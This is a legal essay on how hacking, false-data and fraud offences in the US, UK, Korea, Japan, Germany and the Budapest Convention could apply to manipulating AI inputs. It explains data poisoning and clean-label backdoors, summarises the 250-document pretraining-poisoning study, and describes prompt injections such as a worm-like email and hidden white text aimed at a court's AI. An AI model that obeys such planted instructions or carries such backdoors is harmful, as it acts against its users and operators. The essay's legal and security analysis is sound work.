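# Intent or conduct: how laws define the offence of manipulating what an AI system takes in

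## What input manipulation is, and the parts of a criminal offence

Input manipulation means shaping the data that an AI system learns from or reads so that the system behaves as the manipulator wants. The manipulator can do this without breaking in, for example by publishing a web page, sending an email or putting a sticker on a road sign, which the system then takes in through its normal channels. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, contrasted this kind of trickery with the break-ins that hacking law addresses, and argued that lawmakers would have to decide whether "hacking" now includes tricking.

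To punish the harmful cases, a legislature can forbid an act, such as feeding altered data to a model without permission, so that the act alone completes the offence. Or it can forbid the act only when someone does it for a certain purpose, such as fraud. Many offences mix the two approaches. Legislatures have written few laws for AI inputs, so most evidence about either approach comes from older offences in hacking, false-data, market-manipulation and consumer law.

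### How the manipulation works

A machine-learning model learns from a large set of examples during training, then applies what it has learned to new material when it is in use. A manipulator can tamper with its input at either stage.

In data poisoning, someone places crafted material where a developer will train a model on it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an early example from 2008. Researchers wrote spam emails containing long runs of words common in ordinary mail. A spam filter trained on them came to associate those words with spam and blocked more legitimate messages. A subtler kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, such as an odd phrase or a small patch in a picture.

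Many training samples carry labels, such as "spam" or "not spam", and crude poisoning uses samples with the wrong labels. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech labelled "no hate speech", an error that anyone who inspects the data can see. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker puts the trigger only into samples that already have the correct label. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines the term by whether a human labeller would judge the poisoned samples to be correctly labelled. Clean-label poisoning typically needs more samples to work.

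An adversarial input targets a model that has already been trained. Researchers have made an image classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, and have printed glasses frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly just cropped, masked or blurred the images.

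Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as text, so a model may follow an instruction that it was only supposed to read. Prompt injection exploits this. For example, an email assistant might open a message containing an instruction to send similar messages to everyone in the user's address book. If the assistant obeys, the email spreads like a computer worm. The person harmed is often the model's own user, and the attacker never touches the user's computer.

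Many chatbots search the web before they answer and add the pages they find to the model's input. Anyone who publishes a suitable page can change the answer without retraining the model or hiding an instruction in the page. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes how he got both products to say that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist, a claim he had made up. It took him 20 minutes. Gizmodo later found that Google had stopped repeating the claim and that ChatGPT seemed to have stopped too. Marketers call the commercial version generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means publishing content designed to change what chatbots say or recommend. The term covers both honest and invented content, which is one reason GEO is hard to legislate on.

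### The 250-document experiment

Earlier work on poisoning during pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

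They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model got about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter, so the largest got over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The team wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce nonsense. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the data, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

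It measured nonsense by perplexity, roughly how improbable each token of the output is, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on every size of model, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the outcome depended much more on the number of documents than on their share of the data. The same was true in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

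The finding is narrower than the figure of 250 documents suggests. Making a model produce gibberish is an easy target, and Anthropic noted that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that corrupt code or get round safety guardrails. The largest model tested was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes both points and concludes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. They put the poisoned documents into the training set themselves, whereas a real attacker must first get a developer to collect them, which Anthropic considers the attacker's main difficulty.

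The gap about post-training has since narrowed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that survived clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters and led the finished agents to run an attacker's command. But in their main runs, poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 100 million tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents. The largest model still ran the command on some prompts when poison made up 0.0005% of the text.

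The gap between 100 documents and 250 is awkward for someone drafting an offence. Two people could post the same kind of material with the same aim, one posting 100 documents and the other 250, and only the second would get a working backdoor. Neither could know beforehand whether any developer would collect the pages. Whether the law should treat them alike depends on which parts the offence has.

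### The parts of an offence

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into elements, each of which the prosecution must prove. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for US states to adapt, lists three kinds. The first is conduct, such as publishing a page or submitting a file. The second is attendant circumstances, which are facts that must hold at the time, such as the operator not having given permission or the material being false. The third, which only some offences require, is a result, such as a change in what the model produces. An offence without a result element is complete even if the act has no effect, so it would cover the person whose 100 documents failed. If the offence required a result, that person could be guilty of an attempt at most.

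The mental element is the state of mind that the prosecution must prove for each of these. The Code has four grades, which its drafters defined closely:

- A person acts purposely when it is their "conscious object" to do the act or cause the result.
- A person acts knowingly when they are aware of what they are doing and of the circumstances and, as to a result, aware that it is practically certain to follow.
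- A person acts recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- A person acts negligently when they should be aware of such a risk, and their failure to notice it is a gross departure from reasonable care. Ordinary carelessness is not enough.

Under strict liability, which ranks below negligence, the prosecution does not have to prove any state of mind for at least one element of the offence. The Code mostly limits strict liability to minor violations and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it. If an offence in the Code does not specify a level of fault, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness.

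Some offences add an ulterior intent, a further aim beyond doing the act, such as an aim to defraud. The aim need not succeed.

Finally, some defences excuse or permit an act that would otherwise be criminal, as an exemption for good-faith security research does. A mistake is instead a defence when it shows that the accused lacked the required state of mind. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a company has invited the public to test its model does not know that they lack permission. That mistake is a complete defence if the offence requires such knowledge, but no defence if liability is strict on that point. A mistake about what the law forbids does not normally help at any grade.

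England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, reviews the law of twenty-five states whose fault provisions the Code has influenced. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* follows the Code's definitions almost word for word, with "intentionally" in place of "purposely". Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the four terms were meant for legislatures to use instead of words like "maliciously" that had no fixed meaning. US federal statutes and other countries' codes use their own fault terms, but most of them roughly correspond to one of these four.

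### One clause at every grade

"Intent-based" and "conduct-based" are the ends of a scale. The strict version of the offence, in a deliberately crude form, would read: "A person commits an offence who, without the operator's permission, publishes or submits material that changes what an AI system produces." The table starts with the most demanding version and ends with this one, changing only the words after "publishes or submits material".

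| Mental element | How the clause continues | Someone it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ulterior intent | "... with the purpose of changing what an AI system produces and so defrauding another person" | A fraudster who posts a false bank helpline number for chatbots to repeat, even if none does |
| Purpose | "... that changes what an AI system produces, with the purpose of causing that change" | A shopkeeper who posts new opening hours so that chatbots will give them correctly |
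| Knowledge | "... that changes what an AI system produces, knowing that the change is practically certain" | A shopkeeper who does not care about chatbots but knows that one of them copies the shop's page daily |
| Recklessness | "... that changes what an AI system produces, consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk of that change" | A hoaxer who realises that chatbots may repeat a fake safety warning and posts it anyway |
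| Negligence | "... that changes what an AI system produces, when the person should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of that change" | A hoaxer who never thinks of chatbots, if a court finds that a gross failure of care |
| None (strict liability) | "... that changes what an AI system produces" | Anyone whose page alters an answer |

The purpose row is well towards the intent-based end, but it still covers the shopkeeper, who has done nothing wrong. Wanting to change what a chatbot says is not wrong in itself, and a requirement of intent protects innocent people only if the thing intended is bad. The top row is much narrower than the one beneath it because it refers to fraud. The lower rows also cover the shopkeeper, because under the Code proof of purpose satisfies any lower grade.

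Poisoning fits some rows badly. Someone who posts documents on the open web can rarely be practically certain that a developer will train on them, so extending the offence from purpose to knowledge covers few more poisoners. It covers more people when the target is a known system that reads everything it receives, such as an email assistant. The maker of a backdoor wants the model to misbehave only if the trigger appears, but under the Code a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm that the offence is meant to prevent.

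The table also simplifies by varying the fault for only one element. A drafter could require purpose as to the change in output but no fault as to the missing permission, or the reverse, which would make the offence intent-based in one part and conduct-based in another. Careless wording can decide by accident which elements require fault, because under the Code a single "knowingly" normally applies to every element of the offence. England finds that this rule has caused problems in the courts.

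### Five test cases

Five imaginary people show what is at stake in these choices.

- A promoter takes a client's money to publish fake articles praising the client's product, so that chatbots will find them and recommend it. Tomlinson, Patterson and Torrance, in *Turning Fake Data into Fake News*, foresaw a close relative of this, an arms race between commercial rivals to slant the training data of AI models.
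- A tester sends crafted prompts to a company's live model, uninvited, to find out whether its safeguards hold. Calo and colleagues observed that such researchers do not always know whether US federal hacking law applies to them.
- An illustrator posts pictures online after altering them, in ways that viewers barely notice, to spoil the training of any model that uses them.
- A corrector discovers that a chatbot repeats an error about them and publishes true pages for it to find.
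- An attacker contributes correctly labelled samples to a public data set. Some contain a trigger, and a model trained on them will fail whenever the trigger appears.

All five are trying to change what a system produces. If they succeed without the operator's permission, the purpose version of the clause covers them all, as do the versions that require a lower grade of fault, so the grade of fault alone cannot separate the attacker from the corrector. Falsity separates the promoter from the corrector, but it does not identify the attacker, whose samples are each correct. The illustrator and the attacker do physically similar things but differ in what they are altering and why. Calo and colleagues saw the same difficulty in 2018, when they compared someone who tricks a driverless car with someone who wears make-up that defeats face recognition and found similar techniques with different consequences.

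## Hacking offences: access, damage and permission

Hacking laws mostly distinguish criminals from lawful users by whether they had permission and whether they did damage. The main US example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Congress passed a forerunner in 1984 and the Act in 1986. It protects any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which in practice means any computer connected to the internet. It also lets victims sue, so both prosecutions and companies' lawsuits have shaped how courts interpret it.

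The provisions that matter most for input manipulation are an access offence, section 1030(a)(2), and three damage offences, section 1030(a)(5)(A) to (C).

### The access offence

A person commits the access offence by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding the access they have, and thereby obtaining information. The prosecution does not have to prove any further aim. Purpose instead affects the maximum sentence. For a first offence, this rises from one year in prison to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain, if the access furthered another crime or a civil wrong, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. Section 1030(a)(4), by contrast, applies only to people who act with intent to defraud, so Congress used both approaches in one statute.

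The requirement to obtain information excludes much input manipulation, because someone who posts poisoned documents, or a false claim about eating hot dogs, gets no information out of the system. The offence better fits a user who prompts a model into disclosing data or producing content that its operator has tried to block. The main question then is what counts as authorisation.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, by six votes to three. He had searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for law enforcement. The majority held that people exceed authorised access only when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular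 files, folders or databases. Under this "gates-up-or-down inquiry", someone who may open a folder does not commit the offence by opening it for a bad reason.

The 1984 statute originally covered people who used their access "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend", but Congress dropped those words two years later. The majority treated the change as evidence that purpose no longer mattered. It also warned that the government's reading would make it a crime for employees to send a personal email from a work computer. Justice Thomas, dissenting, relied on property law, under which permission to use someone else's property normally depends on the circumstances.

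In a footnote, the majority left open whether only technical barriers can block access or whether contracts and policies can too. A company's terms of service might therefore still matter if they put part of a system off limits altogether, but not if they only limit what users may do with access they already have.

### Whether a prompt can pass a gate

Chatbot users generally have permission to send prompts, so a prosecutor would have to show that a prompt took the user into a closed part of the system. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, describe the layers that a court would have to consider. A safety filter screens the prompt, the application adds hidden instructions called a system prompt, and the model processes the result. They think there is a reasonable case that prompt injection violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that the Act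 could also be read more narrowly.

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that the code restricting what a model may produce is a gate, and that anyone who deliberately bypasses it accesses the computer without authorisation. The argument relies on a comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker feeds database commands to a website to reach records that should be closed. Kilovaty adds that text generated on the spot is still information obtained from a computer, and that a string of odd symbols added to a prompt can be evidence of intent.

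*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes the opposing view. A user who rephrases a request until the model answers has not bypassed a code restriction or faked a password, and calling that hacking is a stretch. Kilovaty acknowledges part of the difficulty, citing the legal scholar Orin Kerr's distinction between a real barrier and a "speed bump". A refusal that rewording can overcome looks more like a speed bump. The case for liability is stronger when a prompt extracts another customer's records from a database connected to the model, because the Supreme Court has given databases as an example of an area that can be off limits.

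AI companies have reason to prefer the wider reading of hacking laws. Albert and colleagues report that OpenAI, defending a copyright suit, told a New York court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT by using deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use.

The access offence is even harder to apply to an attacker who hides an instruction in a web page or an email. Khanna points out in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that this attacker never passes a gate. The AI assistant reads the page or email, and it already has valid credentials for everything it then opens.

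A 2026 appeal decision appears to make an access charge against such an attacker harder to sustain. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops in customers' Amazon accounts at their request. A district court granted a preliminary injunction in March, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, vacated it on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

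*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person". The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution. They limited the ruling to "access" on the facts before them, and said the result might differ for an assistant with more autonomy or one whose maker's servers contacted the website directly.

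The decision did not concern planted instructions, but its reasoning suggests that a court would look for a person who entered the computer. An attacker who only published a page probably does not fit that description, although a prosecutor could reply that the attacker had taken over the user's tool. Other rules may be easier to apply. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes what appears to be the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court. A litigant had used white text on a white background to tell any AI that reviewed his filings to agree with him. The judge sanctioned him under rules requiring good faith in court filings.

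### Three grades of damage

The damage offences in section 1030(a)(5) differ in the state of mind they require and in whether the offender must have accessed the computer.

| Provision | Act | State of mind about the damage | Maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" | Intention | 10 years if a listed harm follows, otherwise 1 |
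| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation | Recklessness | 5 years if a listed harm follows, otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation | None, but the act must cause financial loss as well as damage | 1 year |

The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 within a year, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to ten or more computers. The maximum sentence for intentional damage rises to 20 years if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious injury, and to life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes death.

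Congress lowered the required fault for damage offences only for people who enter the computer without permission. Anyone else must intend the damage to commit an offence. A hoaxer who carelessly misleads a chatbot therefore does not violate section 1030(a)(5), and neither does a tester who accidentally crashes a model while using an ordinary account. The Act has no exemption for research, but the Justice Department's policy since 2022 has been not to prosecute good-faith testing.

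All three offences require actual damage, but the Act also punishes attempts. Someone who posts too few poisoned documents to create a backdoor could therefore still be guilty if the prosecution proved what they were trying to do.

### Whether a misled model is damaged

The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of a system, a program, data or information. Courts have interpreted availability broadly, so damage does not have to involve changing or deleting a stored file. Calo and colleagues describe three cases. In *Carlson*, the defendant directed thousands of emails at a single address. In *Mitra*, the defendant jammed a police and emergency dispatch system by radio. In *Fink*, an internet provider sent signals that slowed its customers' file sharing, and the court did not require the signals to be malicious.

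Integrity is the harder part for AI systems, because a manipulated model usually keeps running but gives worse answers. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) asked whether each type of attack would amount to the Act's access offence or its intentional-damage offence. They imagined a paid image-recognition service with terms of service based on Google's, and an attacker with an ordinary account and no inside knowledge of the model.

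At that time the appeal courts disagreed about access. The courts covering New York and California took a narrow view, under which a user had to get past a technical barrier to commit an offence. Those covering Texas, Illinois and Massachusetts took a broader view, under which breaking the terms of service could be enough. Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow view, and in *Van Buren* it largely did. The table gives their answers, combines three kinds of data or model extraction in one row, and includes a column showing what the ruling changes.

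| Attack | Access offence in 2020: narrow view / broad view | Access offence after *Van Buren* | Intentional damage, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion by an adversarial input | No / No | No | No |
| Extracting the model or facts about its training data | No / Possible | Probably not | No |
| Reprogramming the model for another task | No / Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Poisoning | No / Possible | Probably not | Yes |
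| Tampering with a model before a user downloads it | Yes / Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting flaws in the underlying software | Yes / Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Probably not" allows for the open footnote about contracts. The damage column stands as it was, since intentional damage does not depend on access.

Siva Kumar and colleagues' examples of evasion include noise added to X-rays so that a model classed abnormal ones as normal, and harmless code from a game added to ransomware so that an antivirus product let it through. They reasoned that in each case the attacker got a wrong answer but destroyed, corrupted or deleted nothing. They thought poisoning very likely is damage, because it corrupts the model. The distinction makes practical sense, because a poisoned model keeps making errors after the attacker has left, whereas a model fooled by a sticker still reads the next sign correctly. The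 Supreme Court gave the distinction some support in *Van Buren* by describing damage and loss under the Act as technological harms, such as the corruption of files, though it was not considering AI.

Their answer on reprogramming is hard to reconcile with this. Researchers got an image classifier to count squares by sending it special queries, without changing the stored model. Siva Kumar and colleagues nonetheless found that such queries impair the system's integrity. It is not obvious why making a model do the wrong task would count as damage but making it give the wrong answer would not.

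Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) raised a difficulty specific to poisoning in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*. Some systems are built to learn from whatever people tell them, and it is unclear when such a system becomes damaged or when harmless inputs become malicious. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay, which learned from its users, within a day because some of them had taught it to post racist remarks. A poisoned model has learned from its data as its designers meant it to, so a court would probably have to measure impairment against what the operator relies on the system to do. By that standard, a backdoor is damage even before anyone uses the trigger, and even if every sample that created it was correctly labelled.

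The standard works less well for a chatbot that searches the web. When the chatbot repeats an invented claim from a new page, its answer is wrong, but the model's parameters and program are unchanged. Because the definition mentions "information", a prosecutor could call the answer impaired information. But then any false page that a chatbot reads could cause damage, and only the requirement of intent would keep ordinary web publishing outside the offence.

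The transmission requirement is another weak point. The poisoner in the 2020 analysis sends data straight to the service, whereas someone who posts documents on the open web waits for a developer to collect them. Khanna doubts that ordinary language hidden in a page counts as a "program, information, code, or command". He also doubts that its author knowingly causes a transmission when an AI agent decides what to do with it. The first doubt seems weak, as text is plainly information. The second is more serious, because a poisoner who hopes that a developer will collect the documents may not know that anyone will. Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone whose purpose was to cause the transmission would meet a knowledge requirement, but the Code is not federal law.

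### Stop signs, make-up and skateboards

In 2018 Calo and colleagues tried the Act on a set of imaginary cases and found that they could argue each one both ways. Four of them involve manipulated input:

- A violent man buys a television advertisement containing a sound that people do not notice. His former partner's voice assistant takes it as a command and posts her location online.
- The founder of a driverless-car company alters stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars read them as speed limits. One car misses a stop sign and crashes, injuring someone.
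- A shoplifter wears make-up that makes a shop's face-recognition system take her for someone else.
- Teenagers supply a credit-scoring model with thousands of pictures of skateboarders, all rated as averse to risk. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and defaults.

The argument for liability is that the sound is a command and the altered sign is information, and that each reaches a protected computer and causes harm. The argument against it is that nobody bypassed a security measure, since the attackers used the devices' intended input channels. Calo and colleagues compared the teenagers to the defendant in *Kane*, who found that pressing buttons in a certain order made an electronic poker machine declare him the winner. The court refused to apply the Act because he had not circumvented any security.

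The argument for liability in the advertisement case depends on counting the physical harm to the former partner as the damage, but the statute treats injury only as a reason for a heavier penalty once there is damage to data or a system. Siva Kumar and colleagues similarly suggested in 2018 that fooling a bank's cheque reader might be covered because the bank loses money. However, the Act defines loss and damage separately, and the offence of intentional damage requires damage.

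If the 2020 analysis is right, the altered stop sign and the make-up are evasion and fall outside both offences, while the teenagers' poisoning is probably intentional damage. Because the Act defines the harm as harm to computers, it would cover a prank on a credit model but not an attack that put someone in hospital. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that a physical attack that hurt bystanders might be difficult to prosecute under the CFAA. Other laws can fill some of the gap. The same paper notes that wire fraud, which has a wider reach, could apply to many attacks that cause financial loss.

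Liability for attempts complicates these cases further. Calo and colleagues asked whether someone who wears such make-up all day attempts an offence at every camera, and whether someone who alters a stop sign attempts to attack every car that passes, including those with human drivers.

### The UK offences

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 relies more on the offender's state of mind. Under section 1, a person commits an offence if they cause a computer to perform any function, intending to secure access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person does not have to succeed or get past a security barrier. Securing access includes having data output from the computer, so section 1 could cover a user who tries to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, knowing that the operator forbids it.

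Section 3 is the closer match for input manipulation. It covers anyone who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows that it is unauthorised, and either intends to cause impairment or is reckless about causing it. The impairment may be temporary, and may affect the operation of a computer or program, access to programs or data, or the reliability of data. The maximum sentence is ten years.

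Unlike the CFAA's damage offences, section 3 does not require any actual impairment. If the act is unauthorised, someone whose 100 poisoned documents fail commits the same offence as someone whose 250 succeed. Recklessness is enough even without unauthorised access, so an outsider who realises that an act may disrupt a system, and unreasonably takes the risk, can be guilty. The intent does not have to relate to any particular computer or program, so an attacker who plants a trigger in a public data set can commit the offence without knowing which developers will use it.

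"Reliability" also covers more than the US definition of damage seems to. *Zezev* (2002) was an extradition case about an intrusion at the financial data company Bloomberg. The English High Court thought that making a computer record that a message came from someone who had not sent it plainly affected the reliability of the data. Data can be unreliable just because it is false, even if the computer holding it works perfectly.

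The offence covers so much that the main protection for innocent people is the requirement that they know the act is unauthorised. An act is unauthorised if the person doing it is not entitled to decide whether it may be done and lacks the consent of someone who is. A tester who honestly but wrongly believes they have that consent therefore has a defence.

### The Budapest Convention

Article 2 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that both the UK and the US have joined, requires members to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right". Each country may add conditions, such as a breach of security measures or a dishonest intent. National legislatures can therefore choose between a conduct-based and an intent-based access offence.

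Article 3 concerns the interception of private transmissions and has little bearing on someone who supplies input. Article 4 covers intentionally damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing computer data without right, and countries may limit the offence to serious harm. Poisoning could fall under Article 4 if a model's changed parameters count as altered data, although the developer's own training run alters them.

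Article 5 covers seriously hindering the functioning of a computer system, and it lists "inputting" data among the methods. It therefore covers input manipulation only when the manipulation seriously hinders the system. A flood of requests that shuts a model down would qualify, but a backdoored model that works normally for almost everyone is hard to describe as seriously hindered. Both Articles require the interference to be intentional, and neither requires a further aim such as fraud.

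### Permission that depends on purpose

All these laws depend on permission, but operators rarely spell out what they permit. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), the English High Court had to decide what a company had consented to by running an email server. The company had dismissed a teenager, David Lennon, who then used a mail-bombing program to flood its server with emails, most of them disguised as coming from its human resources manager. Prosecutors charged him under an earlier version of section 3, which forbade modifying a computer's contents without authorisation and with intent to impair its operation. The trial judge found no case to answer, reasoning that a server exists to receive email and the company had therefore consented to receiving it.

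The High Court disagreed. It accepted that the owner of such a server normally consents to receiving email, but held that this consent did not cover messages sent to interrupt the system rather than to communicate with the owner. Mr Justice Jack compared the owner to a householder, who lets callers walk up the path but does not agree to have the letter box choked with rubbish. The company would have agreed if Lennon had asked to send a single email about his dismissal, but would have refused if he had asked to send all the emails he did. His purpose therefore both made the act unauthorised and supplied the intent to impair.

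The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit dealt with a similar flood differently in *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011). A union in dispute with a building company over a dismissed worker directed thousands of calls and emails at the company's offices and executives. The court rejected the claim that the union had accessed the company's computers without authorisation, because the company let anyone call or email it and the union's hostile purpose did not change that. But the court allowed a claim for intentional damage to go ahead. The messages had reduced the company's ability to use its systems, which counted as damage, and the company had adequately alleged that the union intended this.

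The choice between these two approaches matters for AI developers who collect public web pages, though no court appears to have applied either to training data. Under the reasoning in *Lennon*, a developer's implied consent to take in pages might not extend to one planted to break the model, which would make the attacker's act unauthorised. The corrector, whose true pages are meant to inform, would be much less likely to commit an offence. The promoter falls between the two, because the fake articles are dishonest but are meant to be read and repeated, and they don't interrupt anything. A court would have to decide whether a developer that accepts pages from anyone has also agreed to accept advertising disguised as journalism.

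Under the approach in *Pulte Homes*, the court could leave that question undecided. It would ask whether the promoter intentionally damaged the chatbot, and a model that recommends the wrong product but otherwise works as designed may not be damaged.

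## Offences of feeding a computer false data or improper commands

Several countries have offences defined by the input itself, such as false data or an improper command. A prosecutor does not have to prove that the accused broke into a system, and may not have to prove that they lacked permission to use it. Germany enacted its offence in 1986, Japan in 1987 and Korea in 1995, and the Budapest Convention of 2001 contains two more. China has no close equivalent, but its courts have stretched an offence of damaging computer systems to cover false readings.

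### What each provision requires

| Provision | Act | Result | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Criminal Act, Article 314(2) | Entering "false information or improper order", damaging the computer or its records, or using other means | Impaired data processing and at least a risk of obstructing someone's business | Intention |
| Japan, Penal Code, Article 234-2 | Entering "false data", giving "unauthorized commands", damaging the computer or its records, or using other means | A business computer fails to serve its purpose or works against it, which obstructs the business | Intention |
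| Germany, Criminal Code, section 263a | Using "incorrect or incomplete data", using data without authorisation, or influencing the processing in certain other ways | A changed processing result that causes someone a financial loss | Intention, plus an aim of unlawful financial gain |
| Budapest Convention, Article 7 (forgery) | Entering, altering, deleting or suppressing data without right | "Inauthentic data" | Intention, plus an aim that people treat the data as authentic for legal purposes |
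| Budapest Convention, Article 8 (fraud) | The same acts, or interfering with a computer system, without right | A loss of property | Intention, plus a "fraudulent or dishonest intent" to gain economically |

The Korean wording follows the translation Choi Hojin gives in *인터넷 검색광고의 부정클릭과 부정한 명령입력*, an article on click fraud. The Japanese text is very similar. Its word for "unauthorized", *fusei*, shares its Chinese characters with the Korean word for "improper".

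All five provisions require intention, which in Korea, Japan and Germany normally includes conditional intent, meaning that a person foresees that a result may follow and accepts it. *The Criminal Offense of 'Obstruction of Business' in Korea*, a legal guide from 2026, explains that someone commits the neighbouring offence in Article 314(1) if they merely foresee a risk of obstructing the business. In *Model Penal Code* terms, that is closer to recklessness than to purpose. The Korean and Japanese offences therefore do not depend on a bad motive. They protect innocent people mainly by requiring a false or improper input and a real effect on the computer.

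The German offence and both treaty articles require a further aim and are much narrower. Under section 263a, the loss must follow directly from what the computer does. Someone who gets an automated lender to approve a bad loan by giving it incorrect data fits the offence well. The promoter, whose fake articles lead a chatbot to recommend a product, does not, because shoppers still decide for themselves whether to buy. A separate German offence, computer sabotage under section 303b, covers people who enter data, even true data, with the intention of harming someone and thereby seriously disrupt processing that is essential to the victim.

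Article 7 of the Convention uses a different idea of falsity, based on authenticity. According to the treaty's explanatory report, authenticity concerns at least who issued the data, whether or not the contents are true. An accurate statement issued under a forged name could therefore be inauthentic, and a country need not treat a lie told under the liar's own name as forgery. The data must also be meant for legal purposes, which excludes most of what people publish for chatbots to read.

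Japan and Germany punish attempts at these offences, but Korea has no offence of attempting to obstruct business, so someone there whose false data never affects the computer commits no offence under Article 314(2).

### Fake clicks and the Druking case

Korean courts have interpreted these terms in cases about search rankings, viewer counts and "like" buttons. The Supreme Court of Korea (2022) defines false information as information objectively contrary to the truth, and an improper command as one that differs from the purpose for which the operator runs the system. "Other means" covers any harmful act that directly or indirectly affects the computer's operation and impairs its processing. For all three, the impairment must actually happen, so that the system fails to do its job or does something other than its job.

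The threshold for impairment is low when a system's function is to count. The Supreme Court of Korea (2021) repeated a rule from 2009 that fake clicks sent to a web portal impair its processing once they enter the statistics it uses to rank search results, even if no ranking changes. The portal's business does not have to suffer, as long as there is a risk that it will.

The defendants in the 2021 case had used a program that made a streaming site count viewers who were not watching, and the lower courts convicted them. They had also sold a program for pushing posts up the search results of Naver, Korea's main web portal. The courts acquitted them on that charge because nobody had investigated when buyers ran the program or what false information it sent, and the sellers' server kept no record of its use. Prosecutors still have to prove that false data reached the computer, even if impairment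 may be easy to show once it does.

The best-known prosecution concerned Kim Dong-won, a political activist known online as Druking. From late 2016, his group inflated the number of likes on comments under news articles to help the Democratic Party's candidate, Moon Jae-in, win the 2017 presidential election. They used a macro, a program that repeats a task automatically, which they called King Crab. Daum's *Ruling camp should apologize*, a newspaper editorial, reports over 88.4 million signals affecting about 1.18 million comments. The Supreme Court made Druking's three-year prison sentence final on 13 February 2020, as the reporter Kim Hyung-min writes in *'Comment Manipulation' by Druking Kim Dong-won Sentenced to 3 Years*. The sentence also covered bribery.

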